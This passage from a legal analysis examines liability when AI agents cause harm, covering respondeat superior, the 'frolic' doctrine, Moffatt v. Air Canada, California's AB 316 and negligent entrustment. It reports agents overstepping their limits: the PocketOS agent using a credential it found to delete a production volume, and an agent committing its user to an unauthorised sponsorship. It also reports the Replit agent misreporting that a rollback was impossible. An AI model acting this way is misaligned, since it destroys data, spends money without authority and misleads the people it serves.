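Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, also regards AI systems as instruments with no rights or duties of their own, but reaches a different conclusion. Because AI systems cause harm and have no money, they are "judgment-proof", so the law has to find a human to pay. Lior considers other proposed analogies, such as products, animals and electronic persons, and argues that each still requires finding the human in control. Lior argues it would be simpler to call that human the principal, call the AI an agent, and apply *respondeat superior*. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while the victim can do none of this.

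These are good reasons for making somebody other than the victim pay, and they are close to Weinstein's reasons in *Bushey*. The analogy to employees is weaker, because an employer is liable only for its employees' torts, not for all the harm they do. If a human engineer deletes a database despite taking every reasonable care, the employer usually owes nothing on this ground. Lior wants strict liability for AI accidents, which goes further than this doctrine. To apply the doctrine as it stands, a court would have to decide whether the software had been careless, perhaps by asking whether a competent engineer would have sent the same command. That would have been easy at PocketOS, but it would be much harder where the agent did something no human would think of doing, for good reasons or bad.

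A court would also have to decide whose servant the agent is. Lior would hold "those in control" liable, and concedes that the exact definition of the principal may vary. In the invented example, the engineer gave the agent its task, the company required its use and owned the database, and the agent maker designed its behaviour and could change it with an update. All three had some control, so choosing among them would bring back most of the argument about fault that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

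The choice between the Restatement and Lior decides the case only if every human was careful. Gabison and Xian also disagree with the English legal statement about that situation. No American court appears to have treated an AI agent as an employee, and the Restatement's view is the safer prediction for now.

### When an agent goes on a "frolic"

If an AI agent can be a servant, perhaps it can also act outside its master's service. American and English courts have long held an employer liable when an employee makes a small deviation from the job, called a detour, but not when the employee abandons the job for purposes of their own, which an English judge in 1834 called a "frolic".

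Yao applies this to AI agents. An agent is on what Yao calls a "computational frolic" when it replaces the user's goal with another and acts on it without checking with anyone. Yao says the user's vicarious liability then ends, because the user never endorsed the new plan. The developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design, because it built a system that could do this. Yao's main example is a companion chatbot that drifts, over many conversations, into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves.

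This probably won't help a company whose agent has deleted its customers' records, because Yao also gives courts a rule for deciding which cases count, and a typical deletion doesn't. Under the rule, a court would answer four questions from the agent's logs. The answers are fairly clear for the PocketOS deletion, based on the facts PocketOS's founder reported.

| Yao's question | The PocketOS deletion |
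|---|---|
| Did a human set an overall objective? | Yes, a routine task in the staging environment |
| Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step? | Apparently yes: the agent hit a credential mismatch and deleted the volume to clear it |
| Was the step within the permissions granted? | Doubtful: the token worked, but nobody had supplied it for this task |
| Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Nobody has published evidence of a confirmation |

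The second answer means the deletion wasn't a frolic under Yao's rule. Yao counts a harmful step as a frolic only if it has no such chain behind it, or if it serves a new final aim the user never saw. An unauthorised means to the user's own end doesn't qualify. The fourth answer matters for whether the maker should have required confirmation, but it doesn't change this result. A better example of a frolic would be an agent that was asked to fix a login, began mining cryptocurrency and deleted the database to make room.

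Yao's closest case involves a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He hadn't authorised that, but it was a way of getting to Davos, so Yao treats the agent like an independent contractor who chose a bad method rather than an employee on a frolic. The developer may then be liable for providing no spending cap. A company that lost its database, such as PocketOS, could blame the developer on similar grounds, but it wouldn't get the automatic shift to strict liability.

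More basically, the frolic doctrine fits an AI agent poorly because the agent has no life outside work. The doctrine frees an employer because an employee does have one, and the employer shouldn't have to pay for what happens in it. Friendly's jealous husband is the extreme case. If an agent behaves strangely while running on the company's systems with the company's credential, that looks like a risk characteristic of a business that uses such agents. In *Taber*, Calabresi quoted a California test that supports the same conclusion. The employer pays unless the conduct is so "unusual or startling" that it would be unfair to count the loss among the costs of the business. After the reports of 2025 and 2026, a deletion by an agent is neither unusual nor startling. So if courts did accept the agent as a servant, the user would have to pay under Friendly's reasoning even in some cases that Yao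 calls frolics.

Yao could answer that the developer is better able than the user to stop an agent from drifting, much as Bushey was better able to lock its valves. That is often true, and it is a good reason to make the developer pay as well, but it does little to justify denying customers a claim against the company they dealt with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal also rejected the defence that a company's agent acted alone.

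### Why the rule doesn't repay the employer

Under *respondeat superior*, as the Restatement (Third) of Agency states it, an employer is vicariously liable to "a third party" whom its employee's tort has harmed. The customers are third parties, but the company is the employer, so it can't use the rule to recover its own $2 million loss. In *Bushey*, the rule made the government liable for the damage to the dock, but it didn't help the government recover for its own damaged ship. That claim failed because Bushey hadn't been negligent.

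The rule also makes the employer liable only for torts the employee committed. If the engineer owed the customers no duty, the engineer committed no tort against them, and the company is not liable under this doctrine. Bushey involved a sunken drydock, which is plainly property damage. The customers have lost records and money, and a court may decide that an individual engineer had no duty to protect them from that kind of loss. They would then have to rely on the company's own duty or on their contract with it.

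The doctrine can also reduce what the company recovers when it sues somebody else. The owner of the barge *Anna C* recovered less because its own attendant was away, and the Restatement (Third) of Torts makes this a general rule. If a claimant would be liable for another person's negligence as a defendant, that negligence also counts against its own claim.

Suppose a jury puts 45% of the blame on the company for the exposed credential, 15% on the engineer for turning off the prompts, and 40% on the agent maker. The engineer's share is added to the company's, which brings it to 60%. In a state that reduces the award in proportion to the claimant's blame, the company can recover 40% of $2 million, or $800,000, before the contract's cap cuts that to $60,000. In the many states that award nothing to a claimant with more than half the blame, the company recovers nothing, although its claim would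 have survived if only its own 45% had counted.

Treating the AI agent as the company's servant creates a problem when the company sues the vendor that made the agent. If the company is liable for the agent's carelessness toward customers, the same rule would attribute that carelessness to the company in its own lawsuit, and the vendor could use its product's bad behaviour as a defence. A court would surely find a way around this, perhaps by comparing the agent to a worker on loan from another firm, where courts commonly ask which firm controlled the work. But if the servant analogy needs an exception as soon as a company sues its vendor, that is a reason to doubt it.

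### When the vendor is the employer's agent

A vendor, unlike its software, is a legal person and can be an agent in the legal sense. The leading dispute about vendors as agents concerns hiring. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. He got none of them and was often rejected within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

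Workday replied that it employed only its own staff, not Mobley. The law firm Seyfarth reports that in July 2024 the federal court in northern California rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but let Mobley argue that it was an agent of the employers. The discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, so an agent can be directly liable under them. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court allowed the agent argument because it was plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

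The case is still at an early stage. On agency, the court has held only that Mobley's complaint "adequately alleged" the relationship, in the words of Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Workday later argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants against practices that are neutral on their face, HR Dive reports, but that argument wouldn't settle the agency question. In June 2026 the court let disability claims go ahead on the theory that the software may rely on substitutes for disability, such as gaps in employment, according to FMG Law. No ruling appears to have decided whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether it discriminated.

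*Mobley* is less useful to a company with a deleted database than the headlines suggest, because the court was interpreting statutes that mention agents, and negligence law has no equivalent route to liability. The question of what the customer delegated still matters. A firm that sells a coding tool for an engineer to run probably hasn't taken over anyone's job. A vendor that contracts to manage a company's databases, and uses its own AI agent to do it, looks much more like Workday. It would then owe the company the care that any legal agent owes its principal, though the contract can limit this and presumably would. Calling the vendor an agent could even be unhelpful to the company's own customers if they hoped to hold the company liable for the vendor's carelessness, because an employer generally answers for the carelessness of its employees but not for that of independent firms it hires.

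In the invented example, the engineer was doing the company's work with the tool it required, so the company must answer for the engineer's carelessness in turning off the prompts. If the engineer owed the customers a duty, they can claim their whole $1 million from the company without proving that anyone else there was at fault. The agent deleted the data as a means of finishing its task, so the deletion wouldn't be a frolic even under Yao's rule. The company's liability for the engineer doesn't shift its own $2 million loss to anyone else, and the engineer's share of the blame will count against the company if it sues the agent maker.

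## Moffatt v. Air Canada: can a company say its system acted on its own?

Even if courts treat an AI agent as a tool, a company that used one may argue that nobody at the company did the damage, because no person told the software to delete the database. Air Canada made a similar argument about a chatbot in 2024 and lost. The dispute was over less than C$900, but it drew attention from lawyers well outside Canada.

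### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for a refund on 17 November. In February an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still wouldn't pay.

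Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The duty was easy to establish because Moffatt was a consumer buying a service from the airline.

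Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". That well-known phrase is therefore his interpretation of the airline's argument. The argument he reports was, if anything, worse, since it would also excuse a company from liability for its human staff, and the law has held employers responsible for their staff for centuries. Rivers replied that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply.

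He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 with interest and fees. (He seems to have made two mistakes in adding up the fares, which together left Moffatt C$20 short.)

Rivers gave much less reasoning for his finding of carelessness than for his answer to the airline's excuse. Air Canada gave him no information about the nature of the chatbot, and he doesn't discuss who built it, how anyone tested it or how often it was wrong. He found a lack of care mainly because the airline didn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or check one against the other. A company that produced good testing records or its contract might have done better. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the published conditions on which it carries passengers, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

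The decision also carries little authority. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind any court. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Business Law Today reminds its American readers that this isn't a court decision. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of private lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a small step beyond older cases about pre-programmed tools. But the chatbot may itself have been such a tool, because nobody told the tribunal whether it used a language model, and Moffatt consulted it almost three weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

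### An insurer's computer in 1969

A much more authoritative American court had rejected a similar excuse half a century earlier. Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance with State Farm lapsed in August 1969 because he hadn't paid the premium. He was in an accident that killed a pedestrian at about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' cover and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. Staff processed it through the company's computer, which issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident.

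By then a claims adjuster and two superintendents knew about the accident, or at least knew that Bockhorst's cover was in question. State Farm still sent the notice, and waited more than a month to tell him that he wasn't covered. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the company argued before the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit that the reinstatement was the unavoidable result of "the inexorable processes of a computer". Judge Alfred Murrah answered that a computer follows the information and directions people give it, and wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." State Farm had to cover the accident.

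The court in *Bockhorst* had to decide whether State Farm had waived its right to refuse cover, not whether it had been negligent. Under Kansas law a waiver has to be intentional. The computer had no intentions, so the court relied on what State Farm's people knew. It didn't matter that the department processing the cheque may have learned of the accident too late, because "One hand of the company must be charged with what the other hand knows".

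That part of the reasoning may be more useful after a deletion than the line about thinking like a man. Suppose a company's cloud team knows that a credential in a shared file can delete everything, while the engineering managers know that their staff run the agent with the prompts off. Neither group knows enough to see the danger, but a court following *Bockhorst* could treat the company as knowing both facts. American courts disagree about combining employees' knowledge this way when a claim requires bad intent. This is less of a problem in negligence, because a claimant only has to show what the company ought to have known.

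### Why a language model doesn't fit the reasoning in *Quoine*

Murrah's premise, that a computer does only what programmers direct, was accurate enough in 1972. A Singapore court relied on a similar premise in 2020, in a case about two programs that had traded at absurd prices. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the standing orders there. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update that program, which then couldn't fetch prices from other exchanges. As the orders ran out, Quoine's system wrongly flagged certain customers as possibly unable to repay loans of ether, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. That price was 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate, and was offered by the program of another trader, B2C2. In 13 trades on 19 April, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth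 about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five appeal judges upheld Quoine's liability. Quoine's main defence was mistake. A party can sometimes escape a contract if it was mistaken about the terms and the other side knew it. But no person at B2C2 knew about these trades until they were over, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

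In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal considered what Maxime Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program, knew from the time of programming until the trades. It looked to his knowledge because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Boonen explained that the program needed a price to work from when the exchange had too few orders, and that he chose 10 because a very high price would protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He hadn't designed the program to exploit other people's errors, so the defence failed.

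A language model usually picks each piece of its output with some randomness, so the same request can lead to a harmless command one time and a deletion the next. A developer can reduce the randomness, and the model might then come close to the court's definition. Even then, the court's reasoning wouldn't fit, because the judges also assumed that a deterministic program "will do just what it was programmed to do" and can't develop responses of its own. Training gives a language model billions of numerical values that nobody chose individually, and no engineer at the developer could explain a particular deletion the way Boonen explained the price of 10. There is also no single programmer to ask, because the model developer trained the model, the agent maker wrote the agent's standing instructions, the employer set its permissions and an engineer gave it the task.

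The judgment offers some help because it refers to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's. If that person discovers a problem and lets the program run in order to profit from it, the later knowledge counts. The court was concerned with exploiting a mistake, but it makes sense to count later knowledge when judging carelessness too. An engineer who sees an agent searching for tokens and lets it continue is in a worse position than one who had no warning.

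Quoine also asked the judges to consider whether the traders would have agreed to each trade if they had met on an exchange floor just before it. The majority rejected this as "wholly artificial", since the parties had chosen to trade without a last look. A similar question may still be the most practical one to ask about an agent, because a court doesn't need to know why the model produced a command to decide whether a competent engineer would have approved it. The difficulty over the programmer's knowledge is also much greater in the law of mistake than in negligence, which doesn't require anyone to have had the deletion in mind.

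### California's ban on the defence

A California statute now bars the excuse that an AI system acted on its own. Assembly Bill 316 passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and has been in force since 1 January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, spoke of chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm in her office's announcement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), but the text isn't limited to chatbots or personal injury.

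Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs affecting "physical or virtual environments", so a coding agent that deletes a database should easily qualify. The rule could cover the model developer, the agent maker, the employer and the engineer. It probably doesn't cover a cloud host that merely carried out the agent's command, unless the host used AI itself. The host would hardly need this defence anyway, because it can say that the command was valid.

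Defendants keep their other defences. They can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and, according to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, other people's comparative fault. The Senate clarified these points in amendments made in September 2025 (California Legislature, 2025). A claimant must still prove a lack of ordinary care under the general rule in section 1714. The table applies the statute to some arguments defendants might make after a deletion.

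| Argument | Who might make it | Under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the data on its own | Employer, engineer, agent maker or model developer | Barred |
| A prompt wouldn't have stopped the command | Engineer | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen a deletion | Agent maker | Allowed, but weak by late 2026 |
| The employer left a powerful credential within reach | Agent maker | Allowed, as evidence of another's fault |
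| We tested the agent carefully | Agent maker | Allowed, because it denies carelessness |

Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Its narrowness matters more, because a defendant who can't tell the jury that the agent caused the harm autonomously can still call an expert to testify that no one could have predicted what the agent did. The facts behind these two arguments are nearly the same, so trial judges will have to decide, with little guidance from the text, when evidence about foreseeability amounts to the forbidden defence.

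The statute may make more difference when a jury divides the blame. Without it, a defendant could ask the jury to put, say, 30% on the agent itself, which has no money. The statute preserves comparative fault only for other persons or entities, and an agent isn't a legal person, so a California judge should refuse the request. The statute also bars only defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own. An employer suing the agent maker could apparently still argue this if accused of being partly to blame. An engineer sued by the same employer couldn't, because the engineer would be a defendant who "used" the AI.

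### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has spoken in similar terms. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 he criticised companies for describing AI agents as if they were people, according to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, Ferguson said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". In the fuller version given by Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson said that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the records later showed it doing what someone had told it to do.

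This works well against a company that blames its software, but it doesn't describe the deletions reported so far very well. At PocketOS nobody told the agent to delete anything, and the user at Replit had told a different agent not to change anything. Brinsa makes a better argument from the PocketOS case that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access people had given it. A court can hold those people responsible for granting that access without pretending that they ordered the deletion.

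Ferguson's position is also narrower than his remarks might suggest. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thinks a provider is liable for customers' misuse of its product only if it knows or has reason to know that they will misuse it. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading consumers about what its AI could do. He would probably be more willing to act against a vendor that advertises guardrails that don't work than against one whose customer gives an agent too much access.

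His remarks are not law, as Brinsa points out. Five days later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (SecurityWeek, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). The agency enforces a statute against unfair and deceptive practices. Private parties can't sue under it, so even a successful case wouldn't give a company its $2 million back, but it might bring out internal records about what the vendors knew.

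Autonomy remains a serious argument where the law requires intent. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, who agreed that agents aren't independent of their creators but warned that hacking laws are poorly suited to them. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally. An engineer who asked for a routine fix didn't intend the agent to use somebody else's credential. Negligence doesn't require intent, which is largely why the autonomy argument is so weak there.

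### From statements and contracts to deleted data

*Moffatt*, *Bockhorst* and *Quoine* all support treating the actions of a company's system as the company's own. This seems as sensible for a deletion as for a fare quotation, because the agent runs with the company's permission, on its systems and with its credential. It would be strange if the company were responsible for what the agent wrote to a customer but not for deleting the customer's records.

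The rest of the reasoning applies less well to deleted data. State Farm lost because it was bound by a policy, and Quoine because it was bound by a trading agreement. It made no difference how careful they had been. (Quoine had been careless about its passwords, but B2C2 didn't need to prove it.) Customers whose data an agent has deleted can use this reasoning if their contract guarantees that the company will keep their records safe. If the company promised only to take reasonable care, or the customers are suing someone they have no contract with, they have to prove negligence.

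The negligence claim in *Moffatt* was based on a careless statement. Courts let people recover purely financial loss when they have reasonably relied on such a statement by someone who owed them a duty of care. This long-standing exception to the economic loss rule allowed Moffatt to recover the price difference. A customer whose records disappear hasn't relied on anything the agent wrote, so the exception doesn't obviously apply.

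*Moffatt* would fit an agent's false statement after a deletion much better than it fits the deletion itself. If Jason Lemkin had believed the Replit agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible, and had paid someone to rebuild the database, he could have argued, like Moffatt, that he didn't have to check one part of the company's service against another. Replit would have replied that an agent's guess about a technical problem isn't a company's statement of its own policy, and that anyone about to spend a lot on a rebuild should try the rollback button first. A professional engineer would find that reply hard to answer, but a customer who had never written a program might not.

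Even if a court rejects the excuse that the system acted on its own, a claimant suing for negligence still has to prove carelessness. A company might limit the agent's credentials, test its backups and keep the approval prompts on, yet still lose data because the agent exploited an unknown flaw in the cloud host's system. Although the company couldn't blame the agent, its customers couldn't identify anything it should have done differently. To recover their losses, they would have to show that the company broke a promise in their contract, or rely on a rule that makes it liable without fault.

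In the invented example, arguing that the agent acted alone would not help the company, the engineer or the agent maker, and in California none of them could raise it as a defense. The customers still have to prove carelessness to recover their $1 million in negligence, and their evidence is the exposed credential and the disabled prompts. When the company claims its own $2 million from the agent maker, the maker can use the same evidence to reduce the award before the $60,000 cap applies.

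## Vince v. Wilson: negligent entrustment of an agent or of a credential

The customers could also argue that the company should never have let this engineer run the agent. This claim, negligent entrustment, makes a supplier liable for giving a thing to someone who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. Most of the cases involve cars. Vince v. Wilson, a 1989 Vermont decision, took the idea unusually far by holding liable a woman who had neither owned the car nor ridden in it.

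### The grandnephew's car

Luella Wilson, an elderly widow, lent her 18-year-old grandnephew $6,300 to buy a car and went to the dealership with him twice. She knew that he had no driving licence, had failed the test several times and abused alcohol and other drugs. She told the salesman about the licence and the failed tests, but the dealer still sold her grandnephew the car. A few weeks later, after drinking and smoking marijuana, he drove it off a bridge and injured a passenger, Mark Vince. A jury found for Vince against Wilson. The Christian Science Monitor's *Vermont Suit Raises Liability Issue* puts her liability at $950,000 and reports that she feared losing her home of more than fifty years.

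The trial judge let the jury decide the claim against Wilson but dismissed the claims against the dealer and the salesman. On appeal, the defendants pointed to states that allow entrustment claims only against someone who owns the thing or has the right to control it. Courts in those states had cleared a father who sold a car to a son with a drinking problem and no licence, and a garage that returned a repaired car to its obviously drunk owner.

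Justice Mahady (1989), in *Vince v. Wilson*, rejected that limit for Vermont. He held that the supplier's relationship to the car was only one factor, and that the key factor was whether the supplier knew or should have known why handing it over was foolish. The trial court was therefore right to send the claim against Wilson to the jury, and it should also have sent the claims against the dealer and the salesman.

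The decision alarmed lenders. A lawyer quoted by The Christian Science Monitor wondered whether banks would have to check a borrower's driving record before financing a car. That seems an overreaction, since Wilson lost because of what she already knew about the driver, not because she failed to check.

### What section 390 requires

Mahady took the rule from section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The defendant must have supplied a chattel (a movable physical thing), either directly or through somebody else. Sellers, lessors, donors and lenders all count as suppliers. The user must be likely to handle the chattel in an unreasonably risky way because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise".

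The supplier must also know this or have "reason to know" it. Under the Restatement, a supplier has reason to know something if a reasonable person would infer it from the information the supplier already has, with no duty to look for more. Many courts instead use "should have known", which can include a duty to ask questions. The difference could matter to an employer that has never asked which of its engineers understand the agent.

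Finally, the user's unfitness must cause the harm. A claimant can fail on this point despite good evidence on the others, as the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Midwest Trust Co. v. United Parcel Service, Inc.* (2025) shows. UPS knew that one of its drivers had a long history of cocaine use, and had dismissed him in February 2018. He completed a rehabilitation programme and returned to driving on 3 May. Five days later he missed a stop sign and hit a pregnant woman's car, and her child was born with severe brain damage. The jury awarded $65 million for the driver's negligence but rejected the entrustment claim, apparently because it didn't believe that cocaine had contributed to the crash. Similarly, a company's failure to train an engineer didn't cause the deletion if the agent would have found and used the credential under a well-trained engineer too.

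Section 390 covers only physical harm, which includes damage to property but not purely financial loss. This is a serious obstacle to any claim over deleted data, whoever the defendant is. Not every court repeats the word "physical". *Submitting Theories of Respondeat Superior and Negligent Entrustment/Hiring* (Powell, 1996) lists Missouri's elements, the last of which refers simply to harm to the plaintiff. But nearly all the cases involve injuries or deaths, and the economic loss rule also tends to bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. Customers would have to persuade a court that their deleted records were damaged property.

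### An untrained employee with an agent

The best way to describe a deletion as an entrustment is to say that the employer entrusted the agent to an employee who couldn't use it safely. This fits because the employee is a person, the Restatement lists inexperience, and the employer ought to know whom it has trained.

It is less clear that the employer has supplied a chattel. A coding agent is usually a program on the engineer's laptop connected to a model on somebody else's servers, and the employer mainly provides an account. Courts have faced a similar problem in product liability, where a product was traditionally something tangible. According to Herbosch, they have generally been willing to treat software as a product if it reaches the user in some physical form, but there is a good argument that a system is a service when its maker runs it and charges for the output. A court that wanted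 to allow the claim could also turn to section 308 of the same Restatement, which Powell cites for the employer's version of the rule. That section applies when a defendant permits someone to use a "thing", or to carry on an activity, that the defendant controls. This wording fits much better than "chattel" because an employer controls who may use the company's agent account.

Showing that the employee was unfit is harder. A good example of an unfit user is a marketing assistant who has never used a command line and is given an agent with access to the live database. The engineer in the invented example is a professional who turned off the prompts, and one careless choice doesn't make someone unfit, any more than one missed stop sign makes someone an incompetent driver. The customers would need evidence that the engineer was habitually careless or had never learned what the agent could do.

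### A credential in the hands of an agent

Under a negligent entrustment theory, the company or the engineer entrusted a powerful credential to an unreliable agent. This is legally the weakest of the three theories, although it describes what went wrong at PocketOS better than anything about the user's training does.

Negligent entrustment is a poor fit when an AI agent is the one entrusted, mainly because the agent isn't a person. Entrustment depends on two people's carelessness. In Vermont, Mahady explains, liability arises from the "combined negligence" of the supplier and the user. The UPS jury also had to find the driver himself negligent before it could hold UPS liable for entrusting him with the truck. An AI agent can't be negligent, so the user's negligence is missing.

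A credential is even less likely than a program to count as a chattel, because it is a string of characters that can be copied without taking the original. Some credentials are physical, such as a security key that plugs into a laptop, but an AI agent cannot physically take one.

In many deletions nobody gave the agent the credential either. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to the task. That is closer to leaving the keys in a parked car than to lending the car, and American courts treat such cases as ordinary negligence. A car's owner usually isn't liable for a thief's driving, but courts have been stricter about more powerful machines. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), intoxicated young men started a bulldozer that a contractor had left unlocked overnight, and abandoned it when they couldn't stop it. The bulldozer went through a house and injured the people inside. The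 California Supreme Court held that the contractor had a duty to guard against this. A full-rights credential in an unprotected file poses a fairly similar risk, and the customers can make that argument without calling the agent a person.

### A vendor with a customer it knows to be unfit

A customer is certainly a person, and after *Vince* a seller can be liable for entrustment in Vermont. Claimants have sued gun shops as well as car dealers for negligent entrustment. In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (Missouri Supreme Court, 2016), a mother sued a shop for selling a gun to her mentally ill daughter. A claimant suing the maker of an AI agent would have difficulty proving that the maker knew enough about the particular customer.

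The most developed negligent entrustment claim against an AI company so far is the first claim in Edelson PC's *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco in April. The plaintiff alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. She says OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day. According to the complaint, she reported him in November, and OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but left the account open.

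These are allegations, and the plaintiff hasn't had direct access to his chat logs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, but that temporary order didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh doubts that most of her claims will succeed, partly because her harm seems to be emotional distress without physical injury. A customer whose records have disappeared faces a similar objection. Volokh's other main reason is that the constitutional protection of speech may bar liability for what a chatbot writes, but this should matter much less when the complaint is about a delete command.

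The complaint does identify a difference between online services and cars, since OpenAI could suspend or restore the account whenever it liked. McCready Law describes *Lockhart v. Carlyle*, a Missouri appeal in which the court observed that every successful entrustment claim in the state had involved a defendant with some control over the thing entrusted, or at least the ability to control it. A car dealer gives up control when it sells the car, but an agent maker that runs its product online keeps it, so a control requirement that might have protected the dealer in *Vince* would be little help to the agent maker.

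Few agent makers will have received warnings like those alleged in *Doe*. Replit knew that many of its customers couldn't program, which is the kind of inexperience the Restatement mentions, but it had designed the product for those people. The real complaint is that the product wasn't safe for its intended users, which is an argument about design rather than entrustment. Entrustment would fit better if an agent maker's staff had watched one customer wipe its live database twice and then restored that customer's unrestricted access without comment.

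| Supposed entrustment | Is the user a person? | Is the thing a chattel? | Where the claim is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer gives the agent to an employee | Yes | Doubtful | Proof that the employee was unfit and that this caused the deletion |
| Employer or employee gives a credential to the agent | No | Very doubtful | The agent can't be negligent, and may have found the credential itself |
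| Agent maker gives the agent to a customer | Yes | Doubtful | Proof that the maker knew this customer was unfit |

All three also have to overcome the requirement of physical harm.

### What would prove that the supplier knew

In *Barbagallo v. Gregory* (1988), a mother had lent her car to her son before a fatal accident. The Vermont Supreme Court held that only evidence of her state of mind when she lent it could prove she had the necessary knowledge. The relevant time is harder to determine with an agent, because the employer lets the engineer use it every day and can withdraw access at any time. If a manager learns on Tuesday that an engineer has been approving the agent's commands without reading them, and the engineer still has full access on Wednesday, a court should take into account what the manager learned.

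The engineer's record would be the best evidence that the company had reason to expect a deletion. If the company knew that this engineer's agent had wiped a test database last month and changed nothing, it would find it hard to deny that it had reason to expect another. Complaints from colleagues could be nearly as useful if they described what the engineer was doing. A message from the engineer asking for training might be better evidence than those complaints, since people rarely exaggerate their incompetence to their manager.

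Disabled approval prompts are more ambiguous. A company that can see who has turned them off knows about the habit, but it can call the habit normal practice. The answer would depend on whether the company also knew that the engineer's agent could reach live data.

Vendor warnings and news of earlier deletions show that the agent is dangerous, which is useful in an ordinary negligence claim, but entrustment requires knowledge that the *user* is unfit. A warning would support both claims only if it specified who should use the product. If the agent maker had advised that only trained administrators should run it near a live database, and the company gave it to a summer intern, the customers would have strong evidence that the company knew the intern was unfit.

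General knowledge about a user may not be enough either. In *Estate of Larrow v. Vincent* (2004), a Vermont trial court considered a dealer that had sold a snowmobile to a woman it knew was an alcoholic who had started drinking again. The claimant argued that the dealer should have expected her to get drunk and mishandle it. The court held that the dealer's knowledge fell far short of the knowledge in *Vince*. An agent maker that has only statistics on how many of its customers skip the prompts knows even less about any particular customer, so its knowledge is unlikely to be enough.

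### Choosing an agent as one chooses staff

Entrustment fits agents awkwardly because an agent can fill two roles. It is the dangerous thing when an engineer uses it, and the unfit user when it obtains a credential. Negligent hiring, also called negligent selection, is a simpler comparison because the agent has only one role, the worker the company chose.

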